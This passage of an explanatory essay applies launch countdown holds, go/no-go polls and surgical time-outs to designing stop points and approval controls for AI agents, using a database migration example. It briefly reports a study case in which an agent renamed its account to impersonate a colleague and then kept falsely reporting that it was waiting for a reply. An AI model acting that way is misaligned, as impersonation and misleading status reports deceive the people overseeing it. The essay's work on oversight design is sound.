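# Go/no-go hold points and the authority to stop AI agents

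## Hold points, commit criteria and agent workflows: the basic ideas

A hold point is a fixed place in a workflow that work may not pass until a specified condition is met and, where the rules require it, a named person has agreed. Builders, nuclear operators and rocket launch teams place hold points before steps that are hard to reverse, such as pouring concrete over steel or lighting an engine. Launch teams often use a go/no-go poll to decide whether to proceed, with each responsible person stating in turn whether their part is ready. Surgical teams pause similarly before the first incision.

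AI agents now raise the same problem in office and software work. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or an email account. A tool call is one action that the agent asks software to carry out. Many tool calls only read information, but others delete records or send messages, and a person who spots a mistake a minute later may be unable to undo it.

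A company might give an agent the job of moving its customer records from an old database design to a new one. The agent does this in seven steps. It drafts a plan, writes the migration scripts, runs them on a copy, takes a backup, runs the scripts on the live system, deletes the old tables and emails the customers about the change.

### How an agent works, and why early errors spread

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the current state of the task, decides on an action, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into more stages, including a separate one for retrieving stored information, but the order is the same. In one turn of the migration, the model might read the list of tables, decide to count the rows in one of them, send the query and read the count. The software around the model, called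 the harness, carries out the tool calls and sets limits: a maximum number of steps, a ceiling on cost, a time-out, and a list of actions that need a person's permission.

Each turn builds on the record of earlier turns. If the agent wrongly concludes at turn five that a table is empty, it reads that conclusion again at turn six, and later conclusions based on it can be wrong even if the reasoning is sound.

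Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents built on seven models from 2025. Two people, working from drafts by an AI model, marked three moments in each run: the decisive error (the one that, in hindsight, settled the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were about step 7, step 12 and step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The agent usually had less time to recover than these figures suggest, because the median gap within a run between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step.

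In one of these runs, the agent's second step was a command to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control tool reported that there was no project there.

A run can succeed despite errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

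The same pattern appears in systems where several agents work together. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that the original fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs and no human checked a sample, so these percentages are less reliable than those of Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague in a simulated company, Alex Turner, where a file was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

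Restoring an agent to an earlier state often doesn't fix the error. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and the restored agent would have followed it again. Almost none of these runs touched a system outside the test, so they show how errors spread but not how much damage they do.

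In the migration, then, a person who sees only the next command may see nothing wrong with it, because "Delete the old tables" reads the same whether the new tables are complete or a script has silently skipped a tenth of the customers. A check at that point has to cover the data as well as the command.

### The vocabulary of stopping

Industrial codes define the hold point in much the same way across trades. The petroleum codes collected in IADC Lexicon's *Hold Point*, a drilling-industry glossary, describe a point in a repair "beyond which work may not proceed until the required inspection" has taken place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Licensee inspection* also requires a designated representative's consent before work proceeds, and it bars people from inspecting their own work.

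On a building site, an engineer inspects the steel reinforcement before anyone pours the concrete, because the concrete will hide it. This is a hold point, and the pour must wait for the inspection. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a builder's quality guide, contrasts this with a witness point, which is weaker because the responsible party may come and inspect but the work can continue whether or not they do.

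Nuclear regulators divide the decision among several parties. A Canadian operator refurbishing a nuclear facility needs authorisation at each of four steps before the facility returns to service. According to *Regulatory hold points*, from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the operator submits documents to show that the work is complete, CNSC staff make a recommendation, and the Commission or a designated officer decides.

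A commit criterion is a condition, written down beforehand, that must be true before someone takes a step that is hard to undo. For example, a skipper might decide the evening before not to sail if the forecast wind exceeds a certain speed, setting the limit before waiting passengers can add pressure to sail. US launch regulations, published in the eCFR, require operators to list every condition necessary for flight, including the weather and the readiness of every safety-critical system. Operators submit this list when they apply for a licence, and on the day they must verify every item before flight begins.

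A halt is any stop to work under way. One of its two forms is the hold, after which work can resume where it stopped, as when a bus driver waits at a stop for a passenger running up the street. A built-in hold is planned in advance and happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. NASA put several into its countdown for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon.

An abort ends the attempt and brings the system to a safe state. If a rocket fails to lift off after the command to fly, the launch regulations require the operator to put the vehicle into a safe configuration, keep the public away and keep the flight safety system running until there is no longer a risk that the rocket will fly. The eCFR's *Organization and Definitions* describes a flight abort as "a controlled ending to vehicle flight". An agent that stops halfway through moving a database table has not aborted in this sense,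 because the records may be split between the old and new locations.

Abort authority is the recognised right to end an attempt, together with the means to do it. A driving instructor has both, because everyone in the car accepts the instructor's judgement and the passenger's side has a second brake pedal. An employee may have the right on paper but lack the means, for instance if the only administrator who can revoke the agent's database password is away.

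A waiver is a recorded decision to go ahead even though a criterion is unmet. For example, a university might admit a student to an advanced course without the usual prerequisite, after the head of department signs a form that gives the reason. Under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), every requirement stands unless someone formally grants relief from it. The request must state the requirement, why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk changes and what other measures will manage that risk. Where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk must formally agree to it. Relief takes effect only once the proper authority has approved the request and accepted any added risk, so a signature collected after the event would not count.

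### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Vendors and researchers use "human in the loop" for arrangements that give people quite different powers. The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When an action requires approval beforehand, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse that one action, and waits. In a properly built system, the agent does not take the action if nobody answers. When a person reviews an action afterward, its effect has already occurred and remains if nobody responds. When a person can interrupt at any time, the agent keeps working until someone does.

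Review after the fact suits the migration scripts, since a colleague can read and correct them before anyone runs them. It doesn't help once a mistaken email has gone to every customer. Interrupting an action works only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. Copying millions of records may take long enough to interrupt, but deleting a table may not.

Zhou and colleagues list approval before an action, review after it, and the escalation trigger among the common patterns. With an escalation trigger, the agent runs by itself until the harness detects a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then halts and asks for human input. This resembles prior approval, but software determines when the agent stops, whereas people choose hold points in advance.

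A single product can offer several of these arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that range from full autonomy to user approval of every tool call. An outsider who hears that there is a human in the loop therefore learns very little without knowing which mode is in use.

### Reversibility as a matter of degree

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. Much depends on the word "acceptable", and a plain division into reversible and irreversible hides a good deal. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the tool calls of agents:

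- R0: the call changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1: the agent or its operator can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost.
- R3: recovery takes a person, an outside process or an open-ended effort.
- R4: no recovery or compensation is possible, as when private information has reached outsiders.

The suggested policy gets stricter from R0 to R4. The agent acts freely at R0 and notifies someone afterwards at R1. At R2 it asks permission or stays within a pre-approved budget. At R3 it asks every time, and at R4 it never acts on its own authority.

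On this account, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever restores it already has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

An action's class can depend heavily on circumstances. Deleting a database table that has no backup destroys the only copy, so the action is R4. If there is a backup that has been tested by restoring it, the same deletion is recoverable, though a restore may take hours and brings back the table as it was when the backup ran. If the backup ran at midnight and the table was deleted at six in the morning, six hours of changes are missing unless another log holds them. With an untested backup, the deletion falls somewhere between these two cases, and the company won't find out how much it can recover until it needs the data.

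Waghmare and Sufi's small experiments on SQLite, a widely used database program, support this. The tool they tested made each update permanent before it reported back, so a later "rollback" command could not cancel it. The experimenters could write the old values back if they had saved them first. In another test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the experimenters undid the agent's work by dropping the table. This returned the database to its state before the agent started, but it also deleted the other person's row. A handful of trials on test data cannot show how often this happens, but they show that successfully returning to the starting point can destroy work.

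Raters can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 tools and approved ratings that an AI model had mostly proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the project's own draft labels, and 67 were higher on the scale. The differences depended partly on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could repair it, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

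### Which steps of the migration can the company undo?

Applied to the seven steps, the scale gives roughly the following picture.

| Step | Can the company undo it? | Approximate class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft a plan | Yes, by rewriting it | R0 |
| 2. Write the scripts | Yes, by editing or deleting the files | R1 |
| 3. Run them on a copy | Yes, by discarding the copy, provided it has no link to live systems | R1 |
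| 4. Take a backup | Yes, by deleting the backup file | R1 |
| 5. Run them on the live system | In part; a restore may erase what customers have entered since | R2 or R3, harder with each hour |
| 6. Delete the old tables | Only with a tested backup | R3 with one, R4 without |
| 7. Email the customers | No; a second email can correct the first but not recall it | R4 |

A mistake in one of the easy steps can still cause the harm. Suppose that at step 2 the agent writes a script that skips every customer without a postcode. The trial run at step 3 succeeds because it uses an old copy of the data in which every customer has a postcode. The backup at step 4 also succeeds. At step 5 the script leaves several thousand people out of the new tables, and step 6 removes their records from the old ones. The backup then holds the only copy of those records, and no one has tried to restore it.

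A hold point before step 6 could break this chain if its commit criteria address the danger. One criterion might be that the old and new tables contain the same number of customers, and another that someone has restored the backup on a separate machine. If the counts differ, the head of the database team either holds the work while the agent repairs the script, or aborts and returns the company to the old tables. If the head of sales wants to go ahead anyway, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to grant a written waiver before the deletion.

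Even with a scheme this small, the company has to make three decisions. It must decide where the agent should stop, since pausing before every tool call would use up most of the time the agent saves. It must also decide who may stop the agent, and give those people a control that works. Finally, it must decide how to keep the stop from being overridden when the migration is late and the counts are off by only a few.

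## How a launch countdown is stopped

NASA had to make the same three decisions for Artemis II in April 2026. The four astronauts flew in a capsule called Orion on top of the Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket 32 storeys high. Liftoff was the irreversible step, because the two solid-fuel boosters that supply most of the thrust cannot be switched off once they are burning.

### Two clocks and three built-in holds

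The countdown ran on two clocks. L-minus is the time left until the planned liftoff, and it keeps running through the built-in holds. T-minus marks the team's position in the list of launch steps, and it stops during a hold. In NASA's published countdown, the launch team arrived at its stations about 50 hours before liftoff and started the clock ten minutes later.

The gap between the two clocks equals the planned hold time remaining. When the first built-in hold began, L-minus was 12 hours 35 minutes and T-minus was 8 hours 10 minutes. The difference of 4 hours 25 minutes is the sum of the three built-in holds, which last 2 hours 45 minutes, 1 hour 10 minutes and 30 minutes. After the last hold, both clocks read 10 minutes.

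NASA scheduled the longest hold around the decision to fuel the rocket. The team decided 10 hours 50 minutes before the planned launch whether to begin loading more than 700,000 gallons of propellant. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Today Still Looking Good for Artemis II*, the hydrogen has to be at -423°F and the oxygen at -297°F to stay liquid. Both boil off, so ground equipment must keep topping up the tanks until shortly before liftoff. If the team calls off the launch after fuelling, it also has to drain the tanks.

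The second hold began at L-5 hours 10 minutes, with the tanks full, and ended as the astronauts boarded. The third began at L-40 minutes. At L-17 minutes, during this last hold, the launch director polled the team on whether to go ahead.

During a built-in hold, the T-minus clock and the steps that depend on it stop, but other work continues. In the first hold the team cooled the fuel lines, and in the second the astronauts travelled to the pad. NASA says it includes the holds so that the team can aim for a precise launch time and has spare time for tasks that overrun.

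Launch teams use the spare time. Phil Weber, the lead launch project engineer for Artemis I (the uncrewed test flight of 2022), told NASASpaceflight (2020) that he had never been through a whole countdown in which everything met the requirements.

The team can also call an unplanned hold. In March 2024, the team launching a Delta IV Heavy rocket called one with less than four minutes to go, seconds after the final planned hold had ended. A pump had failed on the pipeline that supplied nitrogen gas to the rocket's pneumatic systems (SatNews, 2024). The team called off the launch for the day and prepared to unload the propellant.

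### Stopping gets more expensive

For Artemis II, the last ten minutes of the countdown, known as terminal count, had four sets of rules for stopping.

| Where the count stops | What the team can still do |
|---|---|
| At T-6 minutes | Wait for the length of the launch window, less the six minutes the count still needs |
| Between T-6 minutes and T-1 minute 30 seconds | Wait up to three minutes and resume; after a longer wait, go back to T-10 minutes |
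| After T-1 minute 30 seconds, before the automated launch sequencer takes over | Go back to T-10 minutes, if enough of the window is left |
| After the automated launch sequencer takes over, at about T-30 seconds | End the attempt for the day |

Going back to T-10 minutes falls between a hold and an abort, because the launch attempt continues but the team has to repeat completed steps.

The order of events suggests why waiting becomes harder. Orion switches to its own power at T-6 minutes. Three seconds later, the ground equipment stops topping up the hydrogen in the core stage, the large central part of the rocket. The core stage switches to its own power at T-1 minute 30 seconds. From then on, the rocket uses up supplies it needs for the flight.

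The Earth and Moon are suitably aligned for a launch for only about a week each month. Newsday (2026) reported that the April opportunity ran until the 6th and the next one opened on the 30th. If the team had called off an attempt on 6 April, the crew would have waited more than three weeks for another.

A rocket that fails to ignite is dangerous to approach. Space Systems Command (2022), which runs the US Space Force's launch range, has its staff assume that a rocket in an unknown state after an abort could lift off without warning. They treat any failure to ignite as a delayed ignition until they can rule that out or 30 minutes have passed. They then make further checks before anyone can return to the pad.

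### What counts as a reason to stop

Sempsrott reports in *Problem Solvers Prepare for Artemis Launches* that Artemis I had close to 490 launch commit criteria and that the launch team monitored about 12,000 measurements.

The weather rules are the easiest to follow. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* include these three:

- After lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, the team must wait 30 minutes.
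- The strongest gusts at liftoff must stay below a limit that rises with height, from 29 knots at 132.5 feet to 39 knots at 457.5 feet.
- The team must not launch if the temperature at two set heights has stayed above 94.5°F for 30 minutes in a row.

Some of these rules have exceptions. For example, the team may launch sooner after lightning if the distance of the clouds and the electric field at the ground meet certain conditions. Meteorologists and engineers worked out these exceptions in advance, so the team can use one without getting a waiver or arguing on launch day that a particular storm is harmless.

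Different steps have different weather limits, so the same forecast can rule out one step and permit another. NASA would not move the rocket to the pad if the forecast gave more than a 10% chance of lightning within 20 nautical miles. For fuelling, the limit was a 20% chance within 5 nautical miles.

The criteria could not cover every danger, so the weather team had to report any other hazard it saw to the launch director, who would decide whether it made the launch unsafe.

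### Why software makes the final checks

At T-10 minutes, a program called the ground launch sequencer takes control of the count. According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), the sequencer pressurises the tanks, transfers control from the ground to the rocket and checks thousands of sensors, among other tasks. NASA says that automating this work reduces risk by limiting human intervention and keeps the rocket's many systems synchronised.

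The timing alone would rule out a check by people. At T-33 seconds, the ground sequencer sends the command that lets the rocket's own automated sequencer take over three seconds later. The command to start the main engines follows at T-10 seconds, and the engines start at T-6.36 seconds. The boosters ignite at zero. This leaves just over six seconds to stop the launch if a running engine has a fault, which is too little time for anyone to read thousands of measurements, let alone discuss them.

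Long before launch day, engineers set the safe range that the software checks each measurement against. The sequencer's operators make sure that the ground and rocket systems run through their steps in the right order. Alex Pandelos, the main operator for Artemis I, told Sempsrott that "if it's not safe to launch, we're the ones that can stop it".

This arrangement works for questions with a measurable answer, such as whether a pressure is within its limits. But an engineer has to judge whether a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor, and that takes time. On Artemis II, such a reading appeared less than an hour before the planned launch.

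### Launch day, 1 April 2026

The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, gave the "go" for fuelling at 7:33 am. The tanks were full by early afternoon, and the astronauts began boarding at about 2:30 pm. The two-hour launch window would open at 6:24 pm.

At 5 pm NASA reported a problem at the Eastern Range, the Space Force's launch range on the Florida coast. It affected the range's link to the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course and threatens the public. NASA would not launch without assurance that the system worked.

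The countdown continued anyway. "At this moment the range is no-go, but that is not stopping us," NASA commentator Derrol Nail announced, according to Newsday. A launch controller hurried to a neighbouring building to fetch equipment from the space shuttle era. Fox News' *Artemis launch live* reported that the team used it to verify the system. By 5:15 pm engineers had fixed the fault and run a test to confirm the fix. Meanwhile, technicians had finished closing the outer hatch over the crew.

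A second problem arose in the launch abort system, a tower on top of Orion that can pull the capsule away from a failing rocket. One of the system's two batteries was showing a temperature outside the expected range, and the team had to find out whether the battery or only its sensor was faulty. The count again continued, but Newsday reported that it could not go past T-6 minutes until NASA was confident in the batteries. SpacePolicyOnline reported that by 6:05 pm the engineers had concluded that the sensor was faulty.

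The Artemis II launch team extended the built-in hold at T-10 minutes to finish what NASA described only as final preparations. On the original schedule, the launch director would have polled the team at about 6:07 pm, but NASA recorded the poll at 6:22 pm, when everyone answered "go". The clock restarted at about 6:25 pm, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35:12 pm, eleven minutes into the window.

Each fault blocked only a particular later step, so neither stopped all work at once. The range's no-go ruled out the launch itself, and the battery problem blocked the count from T-6 minutes onward. T-6 minutes was a sensible limit because the abort system becomes available to the crew at T-5 minutes 20 seconds, and T-6 minutes is the last point at which the count can wait for a long time without going back.

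Letting the countdown run saved time because the engineers could investigate while others closed hatches and finished checks. It was safe only because the count would have stopped at the later point if nobody had solved the problem. In the customer migration, a company could likewise let the agent copy records while someone tests the backup, provided the agent cannot delete the old tables until the test succeeds.

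The range also reported no-go on Artemis I, and that time the launch had to wait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Was Almost ‘No Go’ for Artemis Moon Launch* traces the problem to a failed network switch in the equipment that sends the destruct command. Replacing the switch was supposed to take 70 minutes, and the team then needed more time to test the new one. Earlier that night, a leaking hydrogen valve had interrupted work to top up the tanks. The rocket launched at 1:47 am, 43 minutes after its target time.

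### Who may hold the count and who may say go

Authority over an Artemis launch begins with the mission management team, a group outside the control room that NASA says has 15 core members. The team met two days before the Artemis II launch to review the remaining risks. Its chair, John Honeycutt, polls the members at key decision points and directs the teams running the mission. If something happens during the flight that the written rules do not cover, the mission management team decides how to respond.

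The launch director is in charge of the countdown. Under her, according to NASASpaceflight's account of NASA's plan for Artemis I, the NASA test director runs the control room and three test conductors work through the detailed procedures. The conductors are responsible for Orion, the rocket and the ground systems, and they tell individual operators when to begin each step.

When something looks wrong, a launch project engineer takes over the discussion and moves it to a separate recorded voice channel, where specialists in Florida, Texas and Alabama can join. They ask which systems the problem affects, whether it will delay the count and whether they can solve it while keeping the rocket ready to launch. An odd reading does not necessarily violate a commit criterion. If the test director wants to try a repair, the launch project engineer must say aloud whether the engineers agree. Two more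 engineers stand by in case a second or third problem appears at the same time.

The launch project engineer then recommends "go" or "no-go" directly to the launch director. NASA's *I Am Artemis* calls this the final technical recommendation. The launch director makes the final decision for the launch team, so the people who investigate a fault do not decide whether to launch.

In the poll at L-17 minutes, the launch director needs a "go" from everyone, so any one of those polled can keep the count from resuming. Only the launch director can decide to proceed once all have answered "go". The poll includes the astronauts, whose commander, Reid Wiseman, answered that the crew was "go for launch".

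Published accounts differ on how much power the weather officers have. Melody Lovin of the Space Force's 45th Weather Squadron told Meteorological Technology International that her team makes a go/no-go decision and can stop a launch if conditions break the criteria. According to the Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch*, the launch customer makes the final decision. Malaniak (2026), in *Artemis II Soars*, describes the squadron's work as advice to the range staff. These accounts are consistent if a broken criterion blocks the launch and the customer decides only when the weather is within limits.

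### The range's own veto

The Eastern Range reports to the Space Force, so it can say no to a launch without NASA's agreement. Space Systems Command gives the Space Force sole responsibility for protecting the public during launches that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not license, such as Artemis II. Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022) explains that FAA regulations do not apply when the US government conducts a launch for itself.

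The Mission Flight Control Officer makes the range's decision if the rocket has a destruct system that people operate from the ground, as the SLS does. Before launch, the officer decides whether the range's instruments meet the minimum safety requirements, and may call a hold if they do not. The range must also be able to interrupt the firing sequence, either with a "holdfire" switch in its control centre or by voice contact with the launch team or the pad safety staff.

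The officer may also make the rules stricter during the countdown. For instance, if a tracking radar had been optional, the officer could make it mandatory after another instrument failed. Only the range commander or the commander's delegate may loosen the rules by waiving a mandatory safety requirement. If a waiver is needed during the countdown, the staff may write it up afterwards, but the commander or delegate must still approve it before the launch.

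Commercial launches are governed by part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set out in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*. Each operator must appoint a mission director, who gives the final approval to proceed, and a safety official, who can examine any part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director. The mission director must ensure that all of the safety official's concerns are addressed. The rule does not itself give the safety official the power to stop the launch, so the role is weaker than the range officer's on Artemis II. However, the FAA can halt a licensed launch before flight.

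Part 450 also requires the operator to write down who may order a hold, a resumption, a "go", a "no-go" or an abort, by name or by job title. Those people must have direct access to the live safety information they need to decide. They must use agreed radio terms, and the operator must record the channels. Without these requirements, a person with the authority to stop a launch might not see the data, or might give an order that others misunderstand.

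### Ending a flight after liftoff

At liftoff, when the boosters ignite, NASA transfers control of the mission from the launch director to a flight director and team in Houston. The Mission Flight Control Officer at the range keeps the power to destroy the rocket.

The Space Force writes the rules for using this power before the launch. They should cover three main situations:

- Reliable data show that the rocket has broken a safety limit, for example because its predicted point of impact has crossed a line drawn to protect people.
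- The rocket is flying erratically and the officer judges the risk unacceptable, even though it has not crossed a line.
- Nobody knows how the rocket is performing, and it could still break a safety limit.

The officer needs judgement as well as the written limits, and a loss of data can itself be a reason to act. Some other rockets carry an autonomous flight safety system. Staff load the rules into its computer before launch, and it can then end the flight without waiting for an officer.

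On a crewed flight, the crew must be able to escape before the rocket is destroyed. According to SpacePolicyOnline, if the range had to destroy the SLS, the launch abort system would separate the capsule from the rocket and the crew would come down in the ocean. In the countdown, the abort system becomes available at T-5 minutes 20 seconds, and the test director tells the commander. The flight termination system is armed 50 seconds later.

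Ending a flight can also be dangerous, because the wreckage falls back to Earth. Under part 450, operators who rely on flight abort must allow for the delay between a rule being broken and the safety system acting. They must also design their limits to avoid any abort that would put the public at greater risk than letting the rocket continue.

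## The surgical time-out and the evidence on whether it works

Just before the first incision, a surgical team pauses for a time-out to confirm that it has the right patient, operation and part of the body. The time-out resembles the launch poll, but its effects are much easier to study because researchers can compare thousands of operations with and without it. Too few crewed rockets fly to measure what a poll adds.

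### What the team confirms

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has for two decades required a set of checks called the Universal Protocol. In January 2026 it moved the hospital rules into a new chapter, *National Performance Goals* (2025). OR Manager (2025), a trade publication, reported that the change added no new requirements.

The checks begin well before the pause. Staff match the patient's documents, scans and equipment to the planned operation. If the surgeon could operate in the wrong place, such as the left knee instead of the right, someone must mark the skin. The surgeon normally does this, with the patient taking part if possible. The mark records the chosen site while the patient can still correct it, and it must remain visible after staff have cleaned the skin and covered the patient with sterile drapes. In the customer migration, someone could similarly record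 the number of customers before the agent touches any table.

The time-out comes immediately before the incision, and a designated member of the team starts it. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Comprehensive Surgical Checklist* (2019) notes that the Joint Commission does not specify which member. The surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the circulating nurse (who works outside the sterile area and fetches what the team needs) and the operating room technician must all take part. They must agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure, and the hospital must record that the time-out took place. If a different surgeon performs a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out.

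The World Health Organization's manual for its Surgical Safety Checklist (WHO, 2009) sets out a longer routine. The checklist's 19 items are split across three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. One person, often the circulating nurse, coordinates the checklist and asks the questions aloud.

At the pause before the incision, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse then each confirm the patient, procedure and site. The coordinator asks whether the patient has had antibiotics within the last 60 minutes. The surgeon describes any critical or unusual steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient, and the nursing team confirms that the instruments are sterile. Finally, the coordinator checks that any scans the surgeon needs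 are on display. WHO recommends that each pause take no more than a minute.

### When someone disagrees

Under the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025), which cover outpatient care, the team may not start until it has resolved every question or concern. An earlier version of the protocol, reproduced in *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins*, called this a "fail-safe" mode. The 2026 hospital rules require the team to agree on the three facts but do not repeat the sentence about resolving questions or concerns.

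WHO explicitly empowers the coordinator to stop the team. The coordinator "can and should" keep the team from moving to the next phase until it has dealt with each step. WHO warns that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to think carefully about whom they choose as coordinator.

The checklist also allows exceptions. Before anaesthesia, for example, the patient should be wearing a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. If the hospital has none, the surgeon and anaesthetist should consider postponing the operation. They may waive the requirement to save a life or a limb, but the whole team should agree that the operation has to go ahead. If an essential scan is missing, the surgeon decides whether to proceed without it.

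### Four studies of what happens to patients

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after each hospital introduced the WHO checklist. They counted deaths and major complications that occurred in hospital within 30 days after surgery. They had no comparison group of hospitals that did not introduce the checklist.

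The results led hospitals around the world to adopt checklists. From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with the three months after.

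*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties began without the checklist, and the researchers drew lots to set the order in which the specialties adopted it. In this design, called a stepped wedge, some specialties use the checklist while others have yet to start, so the researchers can separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement over time.

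Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals that had received team training with 34 that had not yet received it. For the training, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together, and coaches followed up by telephone for a year. Staff then held checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings after them. The hospitals already had to perform a time-out, so the study mainly tests the effect of adding training and longer discussions to it.

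The table gives the main results. "Not significant" means that chance could plausibly account for the difference.

| Setting | Operations | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario | 109,341 before, 106,370 after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Norway | 2,212 without the checklist, 2,263 with all of it | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |
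| US veterans' hospitals | 182,409 in total | 1.7% to 1.4% with training, 1.5% to 1.4% without | Not the main outcome |

The Norwegian figures leave out 820 operations in which a specialty had adopted the checklist but the team skipped some or all of it. When Haugen and colleagues included these, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in those 820 operations, lower than the 19.9% before the switch. Either a partly completed checklist helps, or something else was improving at the same time. The result is also less certain than the number of operations suggests, because the study covered only five specialties.

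The order in which the veterans' hospitals trained depended on scheduling and readiness. The trained group started with a higher death rate and both groups finished at 14 deaths per 1,000 operations, so part of the trained group's larger fall may have been a return towards the average. Neily and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching hospitals on their starting death rates and other features, and still found a decline about 50% greater in the trained group. Each additional three months in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

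### Was the Ontario study too small?

The Ontario result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The best estimate was a 9% fall in the odds of death, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Urbach and colleagues contrast this with a review that pooled three earlier before-and-after studies and found a 43% fall in the risk of death, with a range of 24% to 58%. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

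The Ontario study was therefore large enough to rule out the halving of deaths that the eight-hospital study had suggested, but not a modest benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounted to about six fewer deaths in every 10,000 operations. Smaller studies are unlikely to detect a difference of that size. Fewer than 100 patients died in the eight-hospital study, and only a few dozen in the Norwegian trial.

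Among the Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not significant. This group was worth checking separately because 61% of the operations were on patients who did not stay, and those easier cases could have hidden a benefit in the overall result.

The evidence on complications in Ontario is weaker because it comes from administrative records, which the researchers acknowledge are inferior to following patients directly or reading their charts. The records showed surgical-site infections in about 0.6% of operations, compared with 6.2% before the checklist in the eight-hospital study, where trained staff looked for complications. The patients were different, but the records may also have missed many infections. They are much less likely to have missed deaths.

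### Did the teams do what they recorded?

Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study. A checklist coordinator, often a nurse, typically reported whether the team had completed the list. The researchers had no independent observations of what the teams said or did.

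The same researchers subtitled their 2014 follow-up, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" If hospitals underdelivered by not using the checklist properly, their records would look much the same as if the checklist itself were ineffective, because staff can tick a box just as easily without asking the question.

Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where teams completed every checklist item in only 39% of operations after the checklist became compulsory. Compared with patients treated before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed all of it, no lower for those whose teams completed only part, and 57% higher for those whose teams completed none.

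These figures exaggerate the value of finishing the checklist. A team rushing to save a badly injured patient is more likely to skip items, and the patient is more likely to die even if the team completes every item. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from not finishing the checklist.

Two other sources suggest that practice falls short of the rules. In its *Statement on National Time Out Day* (2022), AORN, the US nurses' association, reported that members were worried about rushed time-outs. The Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care* (2025) acknowledges that surgeons still operate on the wrong site, and lists failure to follow safety protocols among the most common causes. Neither source gives a rate, so they cannot show how often teams recorded a time-out without carrying it out properly.

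Poor use of the checklist could plausibly explain the Ontario result, but nobody has shown that it does. Differences in training don't clearly explain why the studies' results differ either. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, while the Norwegian hospitals relied on lectures and printed information.

### Did other changes produce the early gains?

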